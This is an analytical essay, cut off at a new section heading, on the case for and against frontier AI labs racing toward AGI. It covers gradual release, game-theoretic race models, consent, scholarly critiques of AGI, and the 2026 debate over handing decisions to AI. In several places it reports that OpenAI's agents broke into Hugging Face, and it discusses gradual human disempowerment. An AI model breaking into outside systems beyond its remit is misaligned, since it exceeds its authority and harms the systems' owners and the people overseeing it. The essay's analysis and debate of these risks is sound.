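In its *Core Views*, Anthropic gave several reasons for doing safety research on the most capable systems. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in models close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models, including "debate", in which AI systems argue opposing sides to help a human judge. Researchers also need to see how well their methods work as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce convincing proof. *The Checklist*, an essay on the company's safety plans, calls staying close to the frontier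 "perhaps our top priority" for the current period, subject to safety constraints.

Much of this seems right, but it establishes a need for access to advanced models, not a need to own the company that makes them. Outside researchers could study a rival's models if the rival gave them access. Anthropic answers that someone also has to put the results into real products quickly, and that this takes an institution that builds large models and prioritizes safety.

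OpenAI relies on a stronger version of the premise. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), the company says it will need AI systems working alongside its researchers to make enough progress on alignment. There is some evidence that AI systems can help. Fortune (2026) reported that experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached their highest level in mid-August since the company began counting in January 2025. But people still chose the research priorities, and they had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

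But agents that speed up safety research also speed up capabilities research. In 2023 OpenAI said that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress must increase, and a count of experiments can't show whether it has. According to MIRI's essay, an AI able to solve alignment might also already be able to cause a catastrophe, and nobody knows how large the gap between those two levels of ability is, or whether there is one.

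The premise is riskier than it first appears because Anthropic says it does not know how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe. It described optimistic scenarios in which existing safety methods nearly suffice, intermediate ones in which hard work can prevent a catastrophe, and pessimistic ones in which nobody can make very advanced AI safe. In the last case, the company would try to prove the danger and warn others. It admitted that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. A commenter in the forum thread *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* replied that even a one-in-three chance of a really pessimistic scenario was a lot to accelerate towards, and that slowing the race should be a top priority for the company.

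### Gradual release

*Planning for AGI and Beyond* contains the best-known defence of releasing systems gradually. OpenAI argued that people, institutions and lawmakers need direct experience of AI while the stakes are fairly low, and that developers learn from use what they cannot work out in advance. It wanted to avoid giving humanity only one chance to get AGI right. It also said it would significantly change its plans if the balance of risks and benefits shifted, and that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down "at critical junctures".

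Scott Alexander objected on Astral Codex Ten that this argument supports a much slower schedule than OpenAI's. Under a gradual approach, he wrote, a company would release one system, wait until society had adapted and alignment researchers had learned what they could from it, and only then release the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch the Bing chatbot in February, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. He considered OpenAI gradual only in the sense that it didn't do years of secret research and release the results all at once.

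OpenAI restated its view in 2025, describing progress towards AGI as continuous instead of a sudden leap. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* remarked that learning from practical experience also suits the company's commercial strategy. The MIRI essay objected to the word "continuous", which forecasters use for progress that follows an existing trend, even a very steep one. OpenAI itself expected that within a few years AI would begin to change the world more than it has changed since the 1500s. Knowing that such a change is coming does not give people enough time to adapt to it.

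The public has learned a good deal from the release of AI systems. Lawmakers have since written rules for the companies that make them, which would have been unlikely had the systems stayed in laboratories. But people can adapt only to the capabilities they can see. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh treat the gap between companies' public and internal capabilities as a problem in its own right. The larger that gap, the less society can learn from a release about what is coming.

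### The cost in time, and three arguments for paying it

Critics also object that every advance uses up time that safety researchers need, which Alexander called burning "timeline". Even a harmless chatbot can do harm this way if it draws money and rivals into the field. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander cited Metaculus, a forecasting site whose users had expected superintelligence around 2043 but moved their estimate to 2031 after OpenAI's run of advances. He thought this was something of an overreaction. On those figures, the time researchers could count on fell from twenty years to eight.

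Alexander had not asked OpenAI for its reasons, but he set out three arguments that he thought might lie behind its plan.

His race argument is that careful developers should move quickly now and slow down later. It assumes that they have a limited lead, say two years, and can use it only once. Slowing down now would give alignment researchers two more years to study how to stop chatbots from saying bad words. The research would be more valuable if developers waited until just before AI becomes dangerous, because researchers would then have two years with systems that might be able to design weapons.

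The compute argument is that finding the easy improvements in algorithms now would lengthen the period between AI slightly smarter than people and AI far beyond them. Later progress would have to wait for larger computers, which take time to pay for and are hard to hide. Otherwise, a slightly superhuman AI might find those improvements itself and advance rapidly on existing machines. Researchers would want the period to last as long as possible, because the AI would be advanced enough for them to learn from and perhaps still weak enough to handle.

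According to the fire-alarm argument, an AI will eventually do something, such as killing a few people with a drone, that frightens governments and companies into acting together. Developing AI quickly now might lengthen the time between that event and much greater danger, and five years of warning would be far more useful than five months.

All three arguments are for giving up time now to gain more valuable time later. Alexander doubted that this would work. Companies had lost their leads within months as rivals caught up. Alignment researchers told him they already had all the work they could handle with existing systems, and one said that the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing to experiment on. The plan also required companies to become model citizens just as their products became most valuable.

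Later events have mostly counted against the race argument. OpenAI did slow some of its training in 2026, so the talk of slowing down later had some substance. But a developer with a comfortable lead could pause without anyone's agreement, and the companies' leaders have not spoken as if they had such a lead. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would join in. "I think so," he said. Amodei also preferred a joint pause, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange.

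The compute argument depended on computing power growing slowly. Large computers are conspicuous, but their growth has not been slow. Anthropic wrote in the same month as Alexander that the computation used for the largest models had been growing tenfold a year. AI agents also now help with research at OpenAI, and there is no sign that people had found all the easy improvements before those agents arrived.

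Events have supported the fire-alarm argument more than the others. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, several heads of AI companies backed slower development, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter supporting work on the tools needed for a slowdown. Nobody yet knows whether this warning came five months or five years before something worse.

### Soares's comments on Altman's draft

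Altman asked Nate Soares to comment on a draft of *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. Soares later published his comments and added blunter versions, because he feared his polite ones had made large disagreements look small.

He approved of several passages, including the promise to treat the risks as existential and the mention of the Charter's clause on assisting a rival. He objected to sharing access to AGI widely in the short term, which sounded to him like putting a nuclear bomb in every household. Alexander had made the same comparison in 2015.

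Gradual release lets developers practice with weak systems, but Soares did not expect this to remove the problem of having one chance with a much stronger one. He expected sharp changes that the release schedule would do little to smooth out. He also suspected that the argument for gradual release gave people a reason to keep doing work they enjoyed. And he thought alignment research was so far behind that researchers would have many years of useful work to catch up on even if capabilities stopped advancing that day, which contradicts the claim that they need ever newer models.

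Altman's final text included a new sentence on the ratio of safety progress to capability progress, which matched one of Soares's concerns. Soares still thought Altman had reworded the document to accommodate more views without changing his mind on what mattered. If Soares was right, outsiders may learn little about a company's plans from agreement on wording.

### How a race makes careful developers careless

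*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave a mathematical form to the claim that competition erodes caution. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity.

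Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ, and each extra win is worth *se* to it. In return, it adds a risk of ε to the one race in *n* that it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when

*s* = μ / (*en*),

and teams choose full safety if μ is at least *en*. With two teams, full enmity and μ equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so disaster follows half the time. With five teams the figure is 80 per cent. Halving the enmity between two teams brings it down to zero.

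If the two fully hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a leader with a close rival has to cut corners to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues also found that adding teams raises the danger in most cases. Founders who start a new company because they think the existing ones are careless therefore reduce the danger only if their company improves the others' behaviour enough to make up for the extra competition.

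A smaller, invented example shows the incentives more clearly. Two developers each choose to work carefully or fast. The chance of disaster is 5 per cent if a careful developer wins and 20 per cent if a fast one does. Developers moving at the same speed have equal chances of winning, but a fast one beats a careful one 80 per cent of the time. Each developer values its own safe win at 100, the rival's safe win at 40 and a disaster at 0. The table gives one developer's average result for each combination of choices.

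| Its choice | Rival goes careful | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 66.5 | 44.6 |
| Fast | 71.6 | 56 |

When both developers are careful, the race ends safely 95 per cent of the time and each has an even chance of getting 100 or 40, so each averages 0.95 × 70, or 66.5. A developer that switches to going fast averages 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 from its own wins plus 0.2 × 0.95 × 40 from its rival's, or 71.6. If the rival is going fast, going fast gives 56 and being careful gives 44.6. Each developer therefore does better by going fast, whatever the other does. This is what economists call a prisoner's dilemma, because both go fast and average 56 instead of 66.5, while the risk of disaster rises from 5 to 20 per cent.

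Now suppose that a rival's safe win is worth 80. If both developers are careful, each gets 85.5. A developer that switches to going fast gets only 79.2, so mutual care is stable. The two could still end up racing, because against a fast rival, going fast gives 72 and being careful gives 70.2. Each developer's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. In this example, mutual care becomes stable once a rival's safe win is worth about 58, but being careful is the better choice whatever the rival does only if that win is worth more than 87.5.

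*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the claim that the real race is a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that racing is against a competitor's own interest and makes its opponents more likely to race. The remarks by Hassabis and Amodei don't settle the question, because developers prefer mutual care to mutual racing in both versions of the example. The answer depends on whether each developer would stay careful once it was sure the other had slowed down.

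### What the simple race leaves out

Real developers can change speed as they go, and the model from Fudenberg and Koh allows for this. In it, two companies can speed up or slow down at any time while safety advances at a steady rate, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the leading company has moved ahead of safety. The companies race when the danger is low. When it is high, mutual restraint is an equilibrium and racing no longer is. In between, both outcomes are possible, much as in the second version of the example. Restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide their latest capabilities for a while, since one of them can build a lead before the other reacts.

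This is compatible with the 2013 finding that information is dangerous, because the models concern different kinds of information. Knowing that a rival is strong can tempt a company to cut corners, while seeing that a rival has stopped can give it a reason to stop too. But transparency doesn't always help even then. Fudenberg and Koh found in their July paper that faster detection can tempt each company to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. If the companies trust each other too little, they keep racing until a disaster happens.

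The example also counts only what happens to the developers. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the 2013 model assumes a disaster affects all the firms equally and sets each firm's payoff at zero. A founder who expects to die along with everyone else should presumably count a disaster as much worse than losing a race. If we score it at −100 in the first version of the example, each developer gets 61.5 when both are careful and would get 54.6 by switching to fast, so mutual care becomes stable. But a developer facing a fast rival still does better by going fast. Being careful would cut the chance of disaster only from 20 to 17 per cent, and the loss from a disaster would have to reach 380 points before that reduction outweighed the lower chance of winning.

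*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result with a different model, in which players race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. The example suggests that they do so because the size of the catastrophe barely affects a player's choice when that player's restraint would barely change the total risk.

The example also leaves out governments, courts and customers, any of which could make speed less profitable. It omits the possibility that some safety work makes a product better, which a race to the top requires. Unlike real developers, those in the example know their risks exactly. In practice, a company that believes it is careful may be running the 20 per cent risk.

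### The consent objection

A disaster would also affect billions of people who are not in the race. The philosopher Émile Torres argues in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (Truthdig, September 2026) that a few companies are imposing this risk on everyone without permission. Torres recalls that Altman told The New Yorker in 2016 that OpenAI was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world" to elect representatives to a new governance board, but OpenAI never set up such a board.

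Torres asks readers to imagine a fertiliser company in Toronto announcing that its new compound might explode and kill everyone in North America. The authorities would surely step in. Yet by Torres's account, Amodei puts the chance that AI will kill everyone at 25 per cent and Musk at 20. In an earlier Truthdig essay, *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence*, Torres stressed that the complaint rests on the builders' own statements that AGI might be lethal, and does not require anyone to believe that it will be. The researcher writing for MIRI similarly concludes that a company that says its product could cause human extinction has to show that it won't.

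In a 2024 essay, the journalist Sigal Samuel disputed the claim that the public has consented to AGI by using chatbots. Consent normally means informed consent, she wrote, and many users know little about the technology's downsides or feel that they must use it to keep up at work. She also argued that accepting a tool that translates or edits text is different from agreeing to a machine that outperforms people at everything. Samuel wanted voters to decide broad questions, such as whether some kinds of AI should exist at all, rather than technical details. The Ash Center (2024), a Harvard centre that studies democracy, raised much the same question in a paper on whether democracies should allow the pursuit of AGI.

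Not every critic of the companies wants a public vote. Soares, like Torres, wants the companies to stop, but he would give the public a very different role. In his comments on Altman's draft, he agreed that humanity should determine its own future, and that the will of all people should guide what a superintelligence is eventually for. But he thought designing a response to extinction by committee sounded like a bad idea.

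Defenders of the companies can reply that elected governments are free to legislate. Carmakers and airlines also expose people to risks that nobody individually accepted, and legislators decide which of those risks are tolerable. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks developers need permission from each person on Earth, a standard that no technology could meet. It is less convincing for people outside the few countries that could regulate the leading developers. A legislature may also have failed to act because its members didn't understand the risk, in which case its inaction is a poor substitute for consent. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (February 2026) calls for a referendum on technologies that affect all of humanity, but no existing institution could hold one and enforce the result.

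Another reply is that people would also die because of delay. If AGI would cure diseases, people who die while the world waits have also had a decision imposed on them. OpenAI's argument about the size of the benefits lends this reply some support. Its strength depends on how much delay would reduce the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of a little over 8 billion. Even if AGI ended all death on the day it arrived, a year's delay would, on average, save more of the people now alive than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than roughly three-quarters of a percentage point. A delay that made AGI no safer would lead to those 60 million deaths without saving anyone.

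So the reply leads back to the dispute about time. People who think alignment researchers already have years of useful work to do will expect a delay to be worthwhile, while those who think researchers can learn little without stronger models will not. The calculation also doesn't settle whether a company needs permission from the people affected, just as a surgeon who is confident that an operation will save a patient's life still has to ask the patient first.

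## Scholarly criticism of AGI as a goal

Some scholars doubt that AGI is a good goal, or that it is a definite thing a company could build, which arguments about races and consent assume. In 2021, before ChatGPT's release, *How AI Fails Us*, by Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, criticised the vision of large autonomous systems that outperform people in one field after another. It argued that this vision mistook intelligence for something a machine has on its own, when people are intelligent largely through dealing with one another, and tended to leave decisions to an engineering elite. Later critics have mostly offered conceptual arguments and readings of texts rather than data.

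### Six traps

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) make the most systematic criticism of the goal in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. The group of 16, from universities, non-profits and companies including Google, describe six "traps" that keep researchers from choosing good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse. Their argument is conceptual and draws on other people's studies, with no new experiment.

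"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" describes a trap it calls the Illusion of Consensus, in which people assume that they share a goal because they use the same term. Researchers, journalists and companies all refer to AGI but disagree about what it is and why anyone should want it. The paper argues that this disagreement is a problem because it goes unrecognized, unlike scholars' disagreements about privacy and fairness.

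Generality Debt takes its name from technical debt, programmers' term for shortcuts that cause more work later. A developer that promises a system able to do anything can put off deciding what the system is for and how to test it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of "general" in machine learning, such as handling many tasks or many kinds of data, and note that most papers never define the word.

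Some critics argue that vague goals also lead to weak experiments, a problem they call "Supercharging Bad Science". No result can refute an imprecise claim. One group of researchers took a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination", though the word usually means more than that. Researchers also present engineering achievements as scientific findings, and exploratory work as a test of a hypothesis fixed in advance.

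Presuming Value-Neutrality means treating the choice of a goal as purely technical. Even a mathematical definition of "universal intelligence" depends on a view about which abilities matter.

In a Goal Lottery, a field adopts a goal because of luck or money, regardless of the goal's merits. Researchers chase top scores on popular tests because high scores bring funding and reputation, even when the tests are poor predictors of performance in real use. An earlier generation of researchers neglected neural networks for decades while the industry invested in expert systems, which follow hand-written rules.

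Normalized Exclusion is the habit of leaving most people and most academic disciplines out of the decision to pursue AGI. AGI is supposed to change everyone's life, but only a few companies can afford the computing power to pursue it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite press reports of an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that would count AGI as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. That threshold may be sensible in a contract, but people such as nurses or farmers would probably not choose it as a goal for science.

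"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" recommends that researchers state their goals specifically, pursue many goals by many methods, and let more communities and disciplines help choose them. It suggests that institutions could start by spreading computing power more evenly across different kinds of research.

The strongest reply to these criticisms is that AGI needs a better definition, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues take that reply seriously. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper, had already proposed grading systems by level, as engineers grade self-driving cars, and had separated disagreements about goals from disagreements about risks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues grant that such work helps and that some version of AGI might avoid the problems they describe. But they argue that people like AGI because it offers one unifying goal, which conflicts with having many specific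 ones. They also think the term now carries so much cultural meaning that even careful users add to the hype. If the field must have an overall goal, they want it to be supporting and benefiting human beings.

This alternative goal is at least as vague as AGI, and OpenAI already claims to pursue it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say that researchers have established ways of testing whether a technology meets people's needs, which is true of a hearing aid but less obviously true of a machine meant to do everything. Their paper also gives stronger evidence that the traps exist than that AGI makes them worse. Some of the examples, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015, have nothing to do with AGI. Showing that AGI makes the traps worse would require comparing research groups that pursue it with similar groups that don't.

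### Values inside definitions of intelligence

Three of the 16 had looked more closely at definitions a year earlier. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) combined a conceptual argument with a classification of published accounts of AGI. The three argued that intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. To call someone intelligent is to describe what that person can do and to approve of it. Anyone who measures intelligence therefore has to decide which abilities are worth having.

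Psychologists have long disputed what intelligence tests measure. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and some psychologists infer from this that there is a general factor, called *g*. A single common cause would explain the pattern, but so would other arrangements of causes. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring complained that "intelligence is what the tests test". A company that announced AGI based on a set of benchmarks would be open to the same complaint.

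The same machine could count as AGI under one existing definition and not under another. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed measuring the share of human jobs that programs can do acceptably. Suleyman, before joining Microsoft, suggested asking a system to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak wanted a machine to walk into an average American home and make coffee. A brilliant share-trading program with no body would pass Suleyman's test but fail Wozniak's. Definitions based on economic value, like the one in OpenAI's Charter, also tend to leave out work such as looking after an elderly parent at home.

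AGI can be a thick concept and still be meaningful. Health is a thick concept too, and doctors measure and improve it. The three researchers don't object to values in a definition, but they want people who define AGI to admit to their values and defend them. They also want the public to have a say in which kinds of machine intelligence are worth building.

### How the promise of AGI attracts money

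In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that hype about AGI keeps investors interested for years because AGI's promoters promise to transform civilisation at a date too vague for anyone to check. Ordinary hype, by contrast, centres on a product and fades when the product disappoints. The paper is theoretical and draws on public statements and documents from prominent people and companies in the field. Belsunces Gonçalves sorts this material into nine kinds of uncertainty. Four are about AGI itself: what it means, what it would do, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five are about its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics.

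Uncertainty about what AGI means can help a company raise money, because the company can later revise what it promised. A company that promises to treat one disease fails visibly if patients don't recover. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, then the largest funding round for a private technology start-up, although there was no agreed definition of AGI. Belsunces Gonçalves thinks promises of AGI also shape policy, because regulation looks futile if AGI is inevitable and dangerous if the country is in an arms race with China.

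The mechanism is plausible, but the method can't establish it. Belsunces Gonçalves doesn't explain how the statements were selected, so readers can't tell how typical they are. Executives' statements also can't establish why investors paid or legislators voted as they did. The paper places the Future of Life Institute's pause letter six days after Altman's testimony to the US Senate in May 2023, but the letter came out in March. A bigger problem is that it is hard to say what an executive could do that would count against the theory, because it treats optimism, alarm, calls for regulation and attacks on regulation all as hype. Some promises have also been more precise than the theory suggests. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, estimated in 2011 that AGI had a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2028, although without an agreed definition, people may still disagree in 2029 about whether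 it did.

In a 2025 chapter, the AI Now Institute, which does policy research on the power of technology companies, called AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a machine that will solve every problem seems to deserve priority over any particular way of solving one. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, dismissed the climate impact of data centres, arguing that people aren't set up to cooperate on climate change and AI has a better chance of solving it. Companies promising AGI can put off explaining how it will solve a problem by saying that the AGI will work that out, whereas someone selling an ordinary technical fix has to explain how it works.

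The institute compares the pursuit of AGI with the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s. The Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the initiative, partly out of fear of Japan, hoping for general advances in AI, but it failed. This shows that governments have believed such promises before, but not that the current promise is false.

The chapter is more persuasive about expertise. If AGI will soon outdo every specialist, a hospital has little reason to ask its nurses how a new system should fit into their work. Ignoring specialists can lead to mistakes even in science. When researchers announced that an automated laboratory had made more than forty new materials, two chemists who examined the work criticised it for systematic errors.

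### Whether talk of AGI crowds out present harms

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the European non-profit AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make a more philosophical version of the distraction charge. They first object to determinism, arguing that people who treat AGI as certain ask how to align it and stop asking what kinds of AI the public wants and who should build them. Industry leaders do talk this way. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, for example, Amodei describes humanity as entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable".

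Loi and colleagues also reject the arithmetic behind longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. By that arithmetic, if an action has a 1 per cent chance of saving a future that would contain a trillion people, its expected benefit is ten billion lives. That is more than everyone now alive, so it outweighs the benefit of any hospital or election. They reply that the 1 per cent is an opinion, not an observed frequency, and that human rights don't belong in such a sum. The calculation favours people who think ethics is about adding up benefits, though it seems politically neutral because everyone agrees that extinction would be bad.

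They add that this way of thinking suits the companies, because their profits are safe if AI stays under control and won't matter if it doesn't.

It is fair to criticize the arithmetic, but many people who fear AGI don't rely on it. If the chance of disaster is close to the 20 or 25 per cent that Torres attributes to Musk and Amodei, the danger to people now alive is reason enough to worry. These figures are also opinions, but the risk could be large even if critics decline to estimate it.

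Loi and colleagues suspect longtermists of neglecting slow dangers with complicated causes, such as rights violations that weaken democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against a threat. Researchers who study existential risk had already begun to address such dangers. Eight months earlier, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) had argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, the state and culture without any AI seizing power.

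There is little evidence on whether attention to AGI takes attention away from present harms. Loi and colleagues say that the funder Open Philanthropy has put $336 million into AI safety research, but they give no comparable figure for work on discrimination or labour conditions. They also report that a fellowship run by the funder placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. This is evidence of access, but showing distraction would require evidence that the Senate dropped something as a result.

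Loi and colleagues, writing for AlgorithmWatch, accept that future people matter and that research on present dangers and research on future ones could inform each other. They object to a method of setting priorities that always puts one kind of danger first.

### The ideologies behind the goal

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Torres offer a historical explanation of why people want AGI. Their 2024 article in the journal First Monday uses the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping beliefs: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance human beings with technology, and effective altruists use calculation to try to do the most good they can. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's page introducing the article, presents it as an explanation of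 how AGI became a dominant goal in AI.

"The TESCREAL bundle", a 2024 paper by Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres, argues that the framework behind the goal of building AGI is rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. Gebru and Torres argue that racism, ableism and other attitudes of the eugenicists remain widespread among people trying to build AGI, who produce systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. They also argue that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps these people evade accountability.

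In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label is informative, given how loosely connected the beliefs are. The people critics apply it to disagree about what to do. Ben Goertzel, who helped coin the term AGI, opposes regulating it, while Yudkowsky wants governments to shut its development down. A shared ideology doesn't explain much if it leads one person to build AGI and another to try to ban it. The origin of an idea also doesn't determine whether it is right. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which people with no sympathy for eugenics use every day.

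Gebru and Torres also argue, independently of this history, that AGI can't be tested properly. Engineers normally test a product under the conditions in which people will use it, but nobody can list those conditions for a system meant to work in any environment. Gebru and Torres therefore want researchers to build systems for defined tasks and write safety procedures for each. Developers can answer that they test general models for particular dangers, such as skill at hacking, but the Hugging Face break-in showed that this is only a partial answer.

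### What the results of 2026 change

Some of these critics thought the systems themselves were weak. In 2025 the AI Now Institute wrote of the "shallowness of today's AI models" and cited scholars who argued that large models can only reflect, compress or remix what people have already made. It cited a survey in which 84 per cent of respondents called the neural networks behind these models insufficient for AGI. Belsunces Gonçalves described AGI as technically unfeasible.

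In November 2026 Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Mathematicians widely considered it their hardest open problem, according to *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026). Alpoge wrote that he guided the model through the proof until "Claude began to leave me in awe". There was no earlier proof for it to remix. AI systems had also found critical flaws in some of the internet's core infrastructure, an episode that some people call "Black October", according to *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). Critics can no longer reasonably claim that the technology can't do much.

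An AI company can be overpriced even after its AI achieves something in mathematics, because the achievement doesn't show how much profit the company will make. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* that the Nasdaq, an American stock index with many technology companies, lost its entire gain for 2026 in the same week that Meta's AI chief warned that superintelligence was arriving.

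The proof also does not settle the argument about how to define AGI. Mathematicians had stated the Riemann hypothesis exactly long before computers existed, and they can check a proposed proof line by line. Proving it is the kind of specific goal that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend, and nobody needed a definition of AGI to pursue it. Whether Claude is now an AGI still depends on the definition, because proving a theorem about prime numbers is no evidence that a machine can do unrelated tasks, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

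The choice of goals may be as narrow as before, because developers find it easier to train and test models on problems with checkable answers. Who chooses the goals also matters more now. When the systems were weak, a bad choice mostly wasted money, but a capable system can do a lot of good or harm in pursuing whatever goal its developer picks.

### Capabilities and the institutions that use them

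Some critics accept that AI is powerful but think the companies have the wrong picture of the future. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of its effects will depend less on the technology than on people and organisations, which change slowly. Their essay launched a non-profit research organisation, so it is more a position statement and research plan than a finding.

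Kapoor and colleagues sort opinion by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles to that. Many heads of AI companies take the power seriously and neglect the obstacles. So do some of the industry's strongest critics, who focus on slowing down capabilities because they too think capabilities decide everything. Other people see the obstacles clearly but treat existing professions and rules as fixed. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both the power and the obstacles seriously.

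Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. An enthusiast says that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a sceptic replies that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic, but they also ask whether regulators and researchers could make trials faster, for instance by doing some of the testing in computer simulations. If they are right, AGI would not by itself do much for a patient waiting for a trial to finish.

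They also see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and what it can do on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended research on AI, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This matters for forecasts of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development by automating AI research. Such results go out of date quickly, and the researchers plan to repeat the test with newer models.

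Narayanan and Kapoor had set out much of the reasoning in *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay of April 2025 that compared AI with electricity and the internet. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't affect whether the obstacles are real. A more serious problem is that obstacles to adoption slow benefits more reliably than harms. A hospital has to approve a new drug before patients can have it, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone there having to adopt them. Kapoor and colleagues allow for this by calling society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and asking for much more work on it.

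### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the heads of the AI companies began to argue in public about who should be in charge after superintelligence arrives. Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reported that many at Anthropic think people should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. The report relies partly on unnamed sources, but Amodei has made related claims openly, saying that people will want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI and that AI systems might one day lead research and give orders to human scientists. In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people.

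Amodei has also said there will be many cases in which people want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Supporters of handing decisions over to AI compare it to self-driving cars. They say that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, insisting on driving yourself is irrational and perhaps wrong. Likewise, if an AI could prevent disasters better than any official, refusing to let it would lead to deaths.

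Executives at rival AI companies have objected to handing control of society to AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote after the Riemann proof that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and criticised colleagues for lazily treating superintelligence as inevitable. Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had attacked what he calls the industry's "silent consensus" in an October lecture at Harvard. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said that people in the industry accept a future run by machines because they think it inevitable, not because they think it good. One of the principles in OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* is that human institutions should "retain primacy in the direction of world affairs".

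Ball does not seem to have invented the consensus. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes someone at a large AI company who saw no alternative to rule by a hopefully benevolent AI and thought it much better than everyone dying. But one conversation can't show how common this view is. The executives who object to it also have their own interests. They compete with Anthropic, and Mills reports that some AI leaders fear such talk will feed a political backlash against the whole industry. Meta and OpenAI are still trying to build the systems they don't want to hand control to.

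Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control without anyone deciding to give it up, which is a harder problem for Wang and Ball. A company that keeps people in important jobs may lose business to one that replaces them, and a government may face similar pressure from rival states. Ball replied to this kind of worry in the lecture by pointing out that today's AI has put far fewer people out of work than believers in the silent consensus would once have predicted. But he conceded that if companies run by AI began to outcompete those run by people, many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned.

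The comparison with cars also leaves out whether people could take their authority back. A city that permits driverless taxis can withdraw the permit if the taxis start hitting people. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to citizens who wanted to take authority back from AI.

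## What employees and former employees have said

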